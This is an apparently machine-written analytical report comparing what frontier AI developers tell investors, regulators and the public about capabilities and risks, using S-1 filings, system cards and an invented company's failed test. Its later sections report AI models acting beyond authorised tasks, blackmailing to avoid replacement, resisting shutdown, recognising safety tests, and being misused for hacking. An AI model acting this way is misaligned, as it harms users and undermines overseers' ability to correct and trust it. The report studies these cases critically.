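# Consistency of AI developers' capability and risk claims to investors, regulators and the public

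## Who is told what: audiences, documents and kinds of inconsistency

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They tell investors what a model can earn and regulators what might go wrong with it. They ask legislators for some laws and object to others, give customers sales material, and address the public through blog posts and interviews. These descriptions are often of the same model, but different departments write them under different rules, and they do not always match.

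A mismatch interests outsiders because the company that built a frontier model holds most of the evidence about it. Anyone can compare two of the developer's public statements, even though few people can rerun its internal tests.

AI developers also now produce more statements that can be compared. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) explains that new US state laws require safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of training data, confidential risk submissions and incident reports. These add to the securities filings, earnings calls, investor presentations and marketing that companies already produced. Pao, Brien and Quinn, who are partners at the law firm Cooley, are concerned with clients' liability. A company whose two sets of statements diverge may face claims under the AI statutes and, separately, under securities or consumer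 protection law.

### Who sells shares, and to whom

An issuer is a company that sells securities such as shares. A listed issuer's shares trade on a public exchange, and it has much heavier disclosure duties than an unlisted one. In December 2026, some frontier developers are listed and others are not.

Anthropic went public most recently. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI earlier in the year and listed on 12 June, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Rockets Past Estimates and Fuels AI Hype*. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been listed for years, and AI is one part of their much larger businesses.

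OpenAI is still private, but it is already an issuer subject to securities law because it raised $122 billion from investors in 2026. In June it announced that it had sent draft listing papers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and added in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". It now aims to list in the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times.

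China also has a mixture of listed and unlisted developers. Zhipu, which trades as Z.AI, and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, while DeepSeek and Moonshot are still preparing share sales for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026).

The document at the centre of a US listing is the S-1, the registration document that a company files with the SEC before it sells shares to the public. Two terms shape its contents. A fact is material if it is important enough that a reasonable investor would probably take it into account in a decision. A risk factor is a passage that warns investors of something that could harm the company. Anthropic gave 93 of its filing's 335 pages to risk factors, against SpaceX's 38 out of more than 250, by the count in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback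 from runaway AI*. (Long lists are normal in such filings, as the finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out to CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.)

Both definitions take the shareholder's point of view. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says little in the filing about the risks to everyone else. That complaint applies as much to this kind of filing as to Anthropic, because risk factors cover a danger to bystanders in terms of the lawsuits, lost sales or new regulation it might bring on the company.

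### The documents

The main documents in the United States include system cards and safety frameworks. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tested capabilities, hazards and safeguards. A safety framework is the developer's published policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them.

| Document | Main audience | Who can read it | Legal consequence of a false statement |
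|---|---|---|---|
| S-1 | Investors | The SEC alone while in confidential draft, then anyone | Yes. Buyers can sue over a material falsehood without proving intent |
| Annual and quarterly reports, earnings calls | Investors | Anyone | Yes. Investors and the SEC can bring fraud claims |
| Fundraising presentation | Private investors | Those the company invites | Yes. Fraud law covers private sales too |
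| System card, safety framework | Public, customers, researchers | Anyone | Often. Consumer protection law, state AI laws, and securities law if the claim misleads investors |
| Confidential risk or incident report | Regulators | Officials | Yes, under state AI laws |
| Testimony | Legislators | Usually anyone | Yes. A knowing lie to a committee can be a crime, even from a witness not under oath |
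| Lobbying letter | Legislators, officials | The recipients, unless someone publishes it | Rarely |
| Product pages, sales material | Customers | Mostly anyone | Yes, under consumer protection and contract law |
| Essays, interviews, social media posts | Public | Anyone | Sometimes, chiefly when the claim misleads investors or customers |

The number of people who read a document is a poor indicator of its legal weight. An incident report may reach only a few officials, but a materially false one will be unlawful under New York's RAISE Act once it takes effect in January 2027. A chief executive's essay may reach a million readers and carry little legal risk, particularly if the company is private and the essay makes predictions.

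Audiences also get documents at different times. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. The public could not read the filing until October, so for months the SEC's staff had an account of the company that no one else outside the company and its advisers could check. Once an offering is under way, the company may offer the shares only through the prospectus, the part of the S-1 that goes to buyers. Investors can also read the system cards and essays, and many presumably do.

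### Five ways for statements to diverge

The plainest kind of inconsistency is contradiction, when two statements about the same thing at the same time cannot both be true. The best-documented case involves Cruise, a driverless-car subsidiary of General Motors. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her roughly 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. Federal and state rules required it to report what had happened, and the full account reached the public only after California's motor vehicle department suspended its permit. Investors sued. In March 2025, as Pao and colleagues recount, a federal court in Michigan compared the regulatory record with the public statements and let key claims go forward. The court ruled that the investors had alleged enough to proceed, but did not decide whether they were right.

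Selective disclosure means giving important information to some recipients before, or instead of, everyone else. The information can be true. According to Exame, OpenAI told investors that it expected revenue of $105 billion in 2027, and the public learned the figure because the Financial Times obtained it. A listed company that briefed favoured shareholders this way could violate Regulation FD, a US rule from 2000, but the rule does not apply to OpenAI while it is private.

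A third possibility is that the same word has different meanings. OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion of "annualized revenue", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint from the Wall Street Journal. Yet it had told investors to expect $35 billion of revenue for 2026. The two figures are compatible because the first combines revenue from active subscriptions with recent usage projected over a full year, while the second is a forecast of what the company will take in during the calendar year.

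"Superintelligence" has an even wider range of meanings. Researchers use it for an AI system far beyond human ability. SpaceX uses it as the name of a business segment, and much of that segment's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from renting computing capacity to other firms, according to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026). A casual reader of headlines might mistake the segment's $7.56 billion for income from a superhuman AI system, though an investor who reads the accounts carefully would not.

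Courts sometimes define precisely a term that a company would prefer to leave vague. Cruise executives called their cars both "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4 autonomy", and Cruise argued that the phrases were interchangeable, but the court disagreed. Investors would have understood "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. An engineering standard defines "Level 4", however, so the court could measure the cars against that definition.

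When statements differ only in emphasis, all of them are true, but audiences still come away with different impressions. An executive who talks to legislators about catastrophe and to shareholders about growth may sincerely believe in both. A single word can turn a difference in emphasis into a contradiction. Pao and colleagues imagine a company whose transparency report covers incident reporting for one family of models, and whose chief executive then tells investors that the company has robust reporting across *all* systems that customers build on those models. Without the "all", the remark might have passed as puffery, which is praise too vague for a court to treat as a factual claim.

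Change over time is the least blameworthy of the five kinds of inconsistency. In September OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion; by December, after demand fell short, it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Legal deadlines can also create gaps. New York will allow 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident and California allows 15 days, so officials in one state may have an account that officials in the other have not yet received. Change over time becomes a problem when a company corrects a claim for one audience but not for another.

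All five kinds of inconsistency are between one statement and another. A mismatch between what a developer says and what it does is a separate matter. For example, a developer that promises to hold back any model that fails a certain test, and then releases one that failed, has broken a promise even if its documents all agree. Finding such a mismatch requires evidence of what the company did, which comparing documents may not provide.

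### One failed test, told to everyone

Tarnwell, an invented listed company, has a new model that does office work on customers' computers. In March its testers give the model 1,000 simulated jobs and find 60 runs in which it does something outside the authorised task, such as deleting unrelated files. Tarnwell's public safety framework rules out release if there are more than 10 such runs. Engineers add a monitoring program that blocks many of these actions, and when the testers repeat the exercise in April, the count falls to 14. Tarnwell releases the model in May.

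The state regulator receives all the figures in a confidential report: 60, then 14, against a limit of 10. In the system card, Tarnwell writes that the model "left its authorised task in 1.4% of final test runs". Both accounts are true and differ only in detail. But a reader of the system card who does not also open the safety framework will not learn that 1.4% is a fail. The sentence is therefore close to a half-truth, a statement that is literally true but misleads by omission.

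On the May earnings call, the chief executive tells shareholders that the model "passed all our internal safety tests". This contradicts the confidential report, and differences in audience or vocabulary cannot explain the contradiction. A careful outsider could catch the inconsistency without seeing the report, by comparing the system card's 1.4% with the framework's limit of 10 in 1,000 (1%).

The company's lawyers warn in the quarterly report's risk factors that Tarnwell's models "may act outside the tasks that customers authorise". An ordinary reader would take "may" to mean that this has not happened yet, though there is no contradiction. A slide for investors in a private share sale has the heading "unauthorised actions down 77% in a month", which is accurate but flattering in its emphasis. Over lunch, the finance chief tells two large shareholders that a fix due in August should bring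 the count below 10. This is selective disclosure even if the forecast proves correct.

Customers read on the product page that the model "operates only within authorised tasks". The sales staff mean that the model cannot exceed the permissions a customer's administrator has set, but the testers used "authorised tasks" to mean the particular job a user had asked for. If a model has permission to delete any file on the system and deletes one the user did not ask it to delete, it meets the sales staff's definition but not the testers'. The product page and the test report are therefore compatible, but a customer who assumes the testers' meaning is badly misinformed.

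The political statements are harder to classify. The chief executive testifies to a legislative committee that every developer's models sometimes stray from their tasks and that government should set a standard. In the same week, Tarnwell's lobbyists write to oppose the only bill that would set one. Someone can want a standard and still dislike a particular bill, so far the two statements differ only in emphasis. If the lobbyists also claim that internal testing already keeps such models off the market, they contradict the confidential report, because this model failed that testing and Tarnwell sold it anyway.

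In August the fix lowers the count to 3. In a September essay, the chief executive writes that the model keeps within the company's limit. The claim is now true, though it would have been false in May, and it still misleads any customer who is running the May version and doesn't know there is a newer one.

The release in May breached the safety framework, and would have done so even if Tarnwell had made the full confidential report public.

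### Consistency is not truth

The claim on the earnings call and the confidential report cannot both be right, but comparing them does not by itself show which is wrong. Documents that agree can also all be wrong. Suppose Tarnwell's testers had used a faulty scoring program that missed most of the deletions and returned a count of 4. The company would then have told the regulator, the shareholders, the customers and the committee that the model passed, and every document would have been false without anyone lying. A dishonest company could also be consistent by deliberately telling everyone the same falsehood.

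A developer can also keep its claims consistent by making them vague. Pao and colleagues advise companies to use the same vocabulary across all channels and to record the factual basis of each AI claim before making it, which would probably reduce false statements. They also advise using plain, non-technical language in public because a plaintiff will find it harder to measure against a legal or industry definition. This is sound legal advice, but a developer that followed it thoroughly would contradict itself less often because it had told the public less.

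Consistency can make lying riskier. A company free to tell each audience something different can keep its false claims to places where they carry little penalty, such as a lobbying letter or a podcast. If it must give everyone the same account, it also has to put those claims in its S-1 and its reports to regulators, where people who can sue or prosecute will read them.

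## Capability claims compared across audiences

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The same month, OpenAI claimed that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had saturated a difficult reasoning test and that the company had built an "automated research intern". Both companies gave other figures that appear to undercut these claims. Most of the differences arise because a word is defined narrowly in one document and used loosely in another, and few are contradictions. Even so, a reader who sees only one of the two documents can be badly misinformed.

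### AI research at Anthropic

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the public in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "since roughly this summer, AI has been advancing drastically faster". He attributed this mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He wrote that this process was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and gave it as one of his two reasons for asking developers to slow down.

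Anthropic gave three other accounts of the same process over the next two months. Its R&D Automation Index estimated how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models carry out. The system card for a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported whether AI had sped up Anthropic's progress enough to cross a threshold in its safety framework. The S-1 described to investors how Anthropic's models help build their successors.

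| Date (2026) | Speaker and document | Main audience | What the claim measures | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei, essay | Public, governments | Pace of AI progress across the industry, with no unit | "Drastically faster" since about the summer |
| 17 September | Anthropic, R&D Automation Index | Public, governments, researchers | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August | Claude "leads" 26% |
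| 22 September | Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | Customers, researchers, public | Change in the pace of progress attributable to AI | No sustained doubling |
| 26 October | Anthropic, S-1 | Investors | Effect of better models on the company's own work | Development is faster and more efficient |
| 2 November | Anthropic, amended S-1 | Investors | Code contributed per engineer per day, July to September | More than 45 times the 2024 average |

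Amodei's essay and the system card can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Suppose that AI progress ran at 10 points a month on some index in the spring and 18 in the summer, and that help from AI accounts for 6 of the 8 extra points. AI would then have caused most of the speed-up, as Amodei wrote, but raised the pace by only 60%. The word "sustained" also makes the two easier to reconcile, because a change that began in the summer had lasted a few months at most. Amodei was also writing about the whole industry, whereas the system card covers Anthropic.

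METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later produced a figure that would fit both statements. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Many people would call that drastic, though it is just short of a doubling. But the news came on 30 November, so it cannot establish how fast Anthropic was moving when Amodei wrote his essay.

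The Swedish outlet Dagens PS reports in *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* that Anthropic explained its position when it launched Opus 5.5. The company wrote that it had called for a slower pace largely because it expected developers to soon be able to train models that fully automate AI research, and it distinguished those models from today's. This explains how Anthropic could ask for a slowdown and release a stronger model ten days later. It fits the essay less well, because Amodei had described the acceleration as already under way.

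By November, Anthropic was telling investors in its amended S-1 that it could "imminently" reach its safety framework's threshold of drastic, AI-driven acceleration, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). It based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. No current model had reached the threshold, but Anthropic was still evaluating the data and admitted that it had not always recognised past accelerations immediately, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which cites TechCrunch.

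This admission weakens the reassurance in the system card, because a company that notices accelerations late can report in good faith that none has happened. The card and the amended S-1 differ partly because things changed in the six weeks between them and partly because they emphasize different points. Someone who read only the card's conclusion would have thought the threshold was further away and the measurement more reliable than Anthropic later told investors.

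### What Claude "leads"

The 26% in the index is a share of work, not a measure of speed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and graded the work on a scale developed by the research institute Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

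Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. That month, more than 90% of the work, including the part Claude led, was at AL3 or above. None reached AL5, where a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then build, test and deploy the solution by itself.

In everyday English, the person who leads a research project usually chooses the problem. On this scale a human still chooses it, so "leads" has a narrower meaning in the index than most readers would assume. Press coverage made the confusion worse. Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, that Claude "also collaborates" on about 90% of staff's work. A reader could easily take the 25% and 90% figures as separate, although the larger one includes the smaller.

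The figure also depends on Anthropic's own judgement. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that having AI evaluate work done by AI carries risks. Outsiders have little to check the figure against. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued in June that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the direct evidence has to come from inside the developers.

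### Forty-five times the code

Anthropic gave investors the most dramatic figure. According to Infobae, the company reported in its amended S-1 that the average daily volume of code per engineer between July and September was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributions in September. If engineers really produced 45 times as much code, it may seem absurd that progress had not even doubled.

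The explanation is that writing code is only one part of building a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human review of the code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. The law is a formula from computing. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

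1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose that writing code once took half the time needed to develop a model and now goes 45 times faster. The whole job then goes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/45), or about 1.96, times faster. Even if the code appeared instantly, the speed-up could never exceed 2. The half is an assumption, and treating volume as speed is generous, because more code is not always more useful code. But the arithmetic is enough to show that the investors' number and the system card's conclusion can both be right.

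In its June essay, Anthropic gave the public a much smaller multiple than the 45 in the S-1, saying that its engineers were shipping 8 times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. Some of the apparent increase of more than fivefold over the summer may be real, but the two figures use different baselines. The S-1 figure uses 2024, the last full year before Anthropic released Claude Code, its programming tool. The June baseline includes 2025, when engineers could already use the tool, and this higher baseline produces a smaller multiple. Both figures may be accurate, but an investor who saw only the 45 would have no reason to suspect that a different comparison had produced an 8.

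### Models that build models, as a business plan

In the S-1, Anthropic presented the same process as a commercial advantage, claiming that improvements in its models had made developing and serving its technology faster and more efficient, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Dagens PS reports that Anthropic also described continuous, overlapping model launches as part of its business, because customers' usage, and therefore revenue, follows new releases.

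Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, reads "closing the loop" (recursive self-improvement) as the core business plan in the S-1, and he takes Anthropic to be claiming that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. This is one commentator's summary of a long document, but if he is right, Anthropic told investors that it needs the process its chief executive was asking the world to slow down.

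The two positions are compatible because recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) asked for speed limits to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had also told investors that it did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build successive models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. It therefore plans to have Claude do more and more of the work while people stay in charge, and it told both audiences so. The emphasis still differs a good deal. A legislator who read only the essays would learn that recursive self-improvement is dangerous, but might not realise how much of the company's commercial case rests on moving further towards it.

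Anthropic described one decision to both investors and the public, and the investor disclosure made the public claim more credible. In October, Anthropic disclosed among the S-1's risk factors that it had put off pretraining a new model, the first and largest stage of training, for more than a month. In November, Amodei presented a delay of at least six weeks as a safety measure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that the delay can't be verified because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date. Its author still believes that some delay occurred, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

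All the statements in this case can be true at once. People who read only Amodei's September essay are the most likely to draw a wrong conclusion. They could reasonably infer that Anthropic had measured a dramatic acceleration of its own, but the assessment it published ten days later was that AI had not produced a sustained doubling.

### GPT-6 Astra: two scores and several meanings of AGI

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which usually means that a model scores too close to the maximum for the test to measure further improvement. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out by trial and error, and people can solve all of them.

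The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes a model each observation and carries out its chosen move. The Standard harness works the same way for every developer's model, while the Provider Adapter harness let Astra use OpenAI-designed features for managing context. These features matter in a long game because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and they affect which earlier discoveries it keeps.

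OpenAI's claim therefore holds for one setup and fails for the other, where the model missed more than a third of the possible score. The model was the same in both tests, so the 37-point gap came from the surrounding software. The Next Web made this point in its headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026).

Both numbers have reasonable uses. The 99.9% may be closer to the performance customers get when they use Astra with OpenAI's own tools, but anyone comparing developers needs the 62.7%, which ARC Prize treats as the like-for-like figure. In July the foundation had given Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.16%, about half of Astra's like-for-like score. A buyer who used the 99.9% would think Astra had done more than three times as well as Opus 5. Both scores were public, so this is not selective disclosure. However, the same test name covers two different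 measurements, and the word "saturates" on its own would mislead a reader who did not know about the Standard score.

Some coverage went beyond the test to claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning an AI system with roughly the breadth of human ability, had arrived. In September, the Spanish-language newspaper *Expansión* ran an article with the translated headline "AGI has arrived", in which the AI critic Gary Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI. ARC Prize, whose test has "AGI" in its name, stated that it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

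OpenAI's charter (2018) defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A high score on unfamiliar puzzles may be evidence of an ability that many jobs require, but it does not show that a system can do most jobs, or do them with little supervision.

OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, an early backer, used the term AGI differently. The Information reported in December 2024 that under a 2023 agreement the companies would count AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. That test depended on profit rather than ability, so a very profitable product with modest abilities might meet it. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so.

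In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the link between AGI and OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments. Until then, declaring AGI could have changed what OpenAI owed Microsoft, so both companies had a reason to care exactly what the term meant. The payments now run until 2030 whatever progress OpenAI's technology makes, subject to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. A reader who sees "AGI" in a headline cannot tell whether it refers to solving puzzles, doing paid work or making a profit, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

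### OpenAI's research intern

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met this goal by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said that "people still set our research priorities".

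OpenAI also reported that more than half of successful agent tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This does not contradict the claim, because OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, and human interns need help too. But intervention is different from direction. A supervisor who has to step in partway through to rescue the work saves much less time than one who only explains the task and collects the result.

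The figure also leaves out failures. Whenever some attempts fail, the proportion finished unaided must be lower among all attempts than among successes. For example, if the system attempts 100 tasks and succeeds at 60, with human help on 31 of those 60, it completes 29 of the 100 alone. These totals are only illustrative, since OpenAI's published share is consistent with many others. If the 4 to 8 hours refer to a skilled person's working time, they are also well short of the "few days" in the definition, and longer tasks would probably need more help. If they refer to the agent's running time, they cannot be compared directly with the "few days".

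A reader who saw only the announcement would probably picture something more independent than OpenAI's own figures support, because "intern" suggests a junior colleague who can take an assignment away and finish it. OpenAI defines the term more modestly, and anyone who read that definition alongside the intervention figure would have a fairly accurate picture. The announcement differs from the definition and figure in emphasis, and using a familiar job title in an unfamiliar technical sense makes the difference worse.

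In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam disputes the sense of momentum, reading OpenAI's chart of performance on its real research tasks as flat. OpenAI could still be right that it had reached its goal, since a system can meet a fixed standard without improving from one model to the next. But the company titled its post *Research acceleration* and in it set a March 2028 target for a fully fledged automated researcher. An investor who reads that one milestone has been reached and another is 18 months away will naturally assume steady progress between them. If Naam has read the chart correctly, flat performance on real research tasks is evidence against that.

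## Risk and safety claims compared across audiences

Risk claims are harder to compare than capability claims because few of them come with a score. A company that calls its own product dangerous may be warning people, protecting itself from lawsuits, or both. It is still fairly reliable to compare a warning with the events that had already happened when the company issued it, or to compare what a company asks lawmakers to do with what it tells everyone else.

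### Anthropic's risk factors

Risk factors took up 28% of Anthropic's S-1 of 26 October 2026. In SpaceX's filing they took up 15% at most, even though they had to cover rockets and satellites as well as AI. A different method of counting also shows the gap. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, counted only the main body of a draft that Reuters reviewed in September and found roughly 80 pages of risks out of 261, against about 38 out of 277 for SpaceX. Anthropic's draft had only 48 pages on the business itself.

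The most alarming claim takes up little of that space. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic discussed concerns that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse or weaponise them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek account that draws on Politico, reports that Anthropic attributed the warning to researchers and policymakers. Anthropic could accurately report that others had given this warning without taking a position on how large the danger is.

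Anthropic gave other warnings in its own voice, but they usually end with harm to the company, as is normal for risk factors. It told investors that if its models develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, the results could include safety incidents, new regulation, damage to its reputation and a weaker business. The State of AI, an industry site, had predicted this kind of "translation" of safety risks into business risks before the filing, arguing that the rules for risk factors are written as if the worst outcome is financial.

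The risk of extinction fits that format badly. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* compares the company's shares with its bonds and notes that if AI kills everyone, the two perform identically. By the same logic, the risk gives investors no reason to prefer a rival's shares either, even though it is the one that people who own no shares would most want to know about.

Anthropic came closest to describing the harm itself in a passage about insurance. According to CBS News, the company wrote that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole industry, to cover. Investors need to know this because the company might have to bear the uninsured losses. It also matters to bystanders, because there might not be enough money to compensate them.

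### What might happen and what already had

A warning that something "could" happen misleads if it already has, and US courts have let some investors sue over such wording. Anthropic had almost five months between its confidential draft and its public filing to word its warnings accurately, and a series of incidents and disclosures came during that time.

| Risk | How Anthropic worded it for investors | What had already happened |
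|---|---|---|
| A model gets into other organisations' systems | Models could do this, with recent cybersecurity incidents as an example | Anthropic's models breached three organisations during evaluations |
| State-backed hackers misuse Claude | As a past event | A Chinese state-sponsored group did so in 2025 |
| A model resorts to blackmail | Models could do this | Claude Opus 4 did so in a fictional test scenario |
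| A model recognises a safety test | "Potential" awareness, in the September draft | Claude Sonnet 4.5 told testers that it thought they were testing it |
| Officials punish Anthropic for its views | Possible, including in government purchasing | The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk |

Anthropic does best at disclosing real incidents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents to explain how autonomous AI can produce unintended results. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that it told investors about the hacking group that had manipulated its programming tool to try to break into roughly 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases. An investor who read those passages would understand that misuse and unauthorised access are more than theoretical risks.

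Anthropic described test results in weaker terms to investors than in its system card. It told investors that its models could "resist shutdown" or behave in ways "resembling blackmail". Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 had described a test in which the model read a fictional company's emails and learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the replacement as sharing its values. The word "could" is defensible because the test differed from real use and Anthropic had designed it to leave the model few other options. Still, an investor who saw the 84% figure would probably read the risk factor differently.

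Similarly, Anthropic wrote in the draft that its models' "potential" awareness of being evaluated significantly limits its ability to assess safety. A year earlier, its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reported that the model sometimes said it suspected it was being tested. The limitation therefore already existed when investors read about it, though by "potential" Anthropic may have meant that nobody knows how often a model recognizes a test without saying so.

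On political risk, Anthropic in effect told shareholders that its candour with the public about AI's dangers can cost them money. According to Newsbeast, it warned that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could bring investigations, selective enforcement, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions affecting its staff. It acknowledged that these positions had already drawn criticism from influential politicians and regulators. By then, the Pentagon had applied its supply-chain label after Anthropic refused to let it use the company's tools in certain offensive operations.

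### Muted or unusually frank?

Anthropic staff have spoken more bluntly outside the filing. In November 2025 Amodei told 60 Minutes that the company was thinking about "losing control of the model", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. In September 2026 he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. The same month Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, put the chance that AI kills humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

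In its S-1, Anthropic told investors that as AI systems gain autonomy, they could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". This is close in substance to what Amodei wrote but milder, since it gives no date and does not mention a takeover of the internet.

In thezvi, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He objects that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it treated alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

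Others were struck by how much Anthropic admitted. Wang and Soni point out that few if any companies have suggested to investors that their technology could cause human extinction. In early September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had raised the question of how the lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would word such a risk factor at all. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic wanted investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI even though it admitted that safety might not keep up.

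Both readings are right because the filing is frank by the standards of a prospectus but muted by Anthropic's own. Mowshowitz's baseline is better for judging whether a company tells everyone the same thing, but his comparison shows a difference in emphasis, not a contradiction. Before the filing, The State of AI argued that Hubinger's public statement would contradict Anthropic if the company underplayed the risk. But Hubinger gave a personal estimate, and Anthropic did not deny the danger or offer a lower number.

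The risk section is also a poor test of whether Anthropic means what it says, because a company runs far less legal risk by overstating the dangers of its models than by falsely claiming they are safe. Critics have long accused Amodei of exaggerating AI's dangers to promote the company, and the fact that the warnings were kept in a document that carries legal liability is weak evidence against that charge.

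Investors who read only Anthropic's draft prospectus learned less about its safety spending than the public did. Wang and Soni found no figure for that spending in the draft. Earlier in September, Anthropic had told the public that safety work took up roughly 6% of its research computing power during one week in July. That is a partial measure, since it covers only one week and computing power is only one cost. In the draft, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, but also expressed the belief that the market would reward companies for building trustworthy AI.

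### The pledge to pause

In its first safety framework, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The promise made the company's warnings more credible because it meant Anthropic would have to hold back its own work if it fell short. A rewritten framework without the promise took effect on 24 February 2026. The newsletter Transformer called the change "the end of voluntary pauses", and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

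Anthropic's 2023 promise made the decision to stop depend on whether it could make its models safe, but under the 2026 version the decision also depends on how close its rivals are. Anthropic would no longer have to stop if it found that its safeguards for a new model were inadequate while another developer was a month behind.

The company has been fairly consistent since then. In September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic took the same position with investors, saying it would unilaterally accept outside evaluators inside the company but would slow frontier development only together with others. He also thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Its decision to delay a training run by more than a month gives his view some support.

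Anthropic had changed its policy openly, and the public, legislators and shareholders could all learn the same policy. But anyone who had trusted the company because of its 2023 promise now had a weaker assurance, and a rule against telling different audiences different things would not have prevented that.

### Other companies' risk sections

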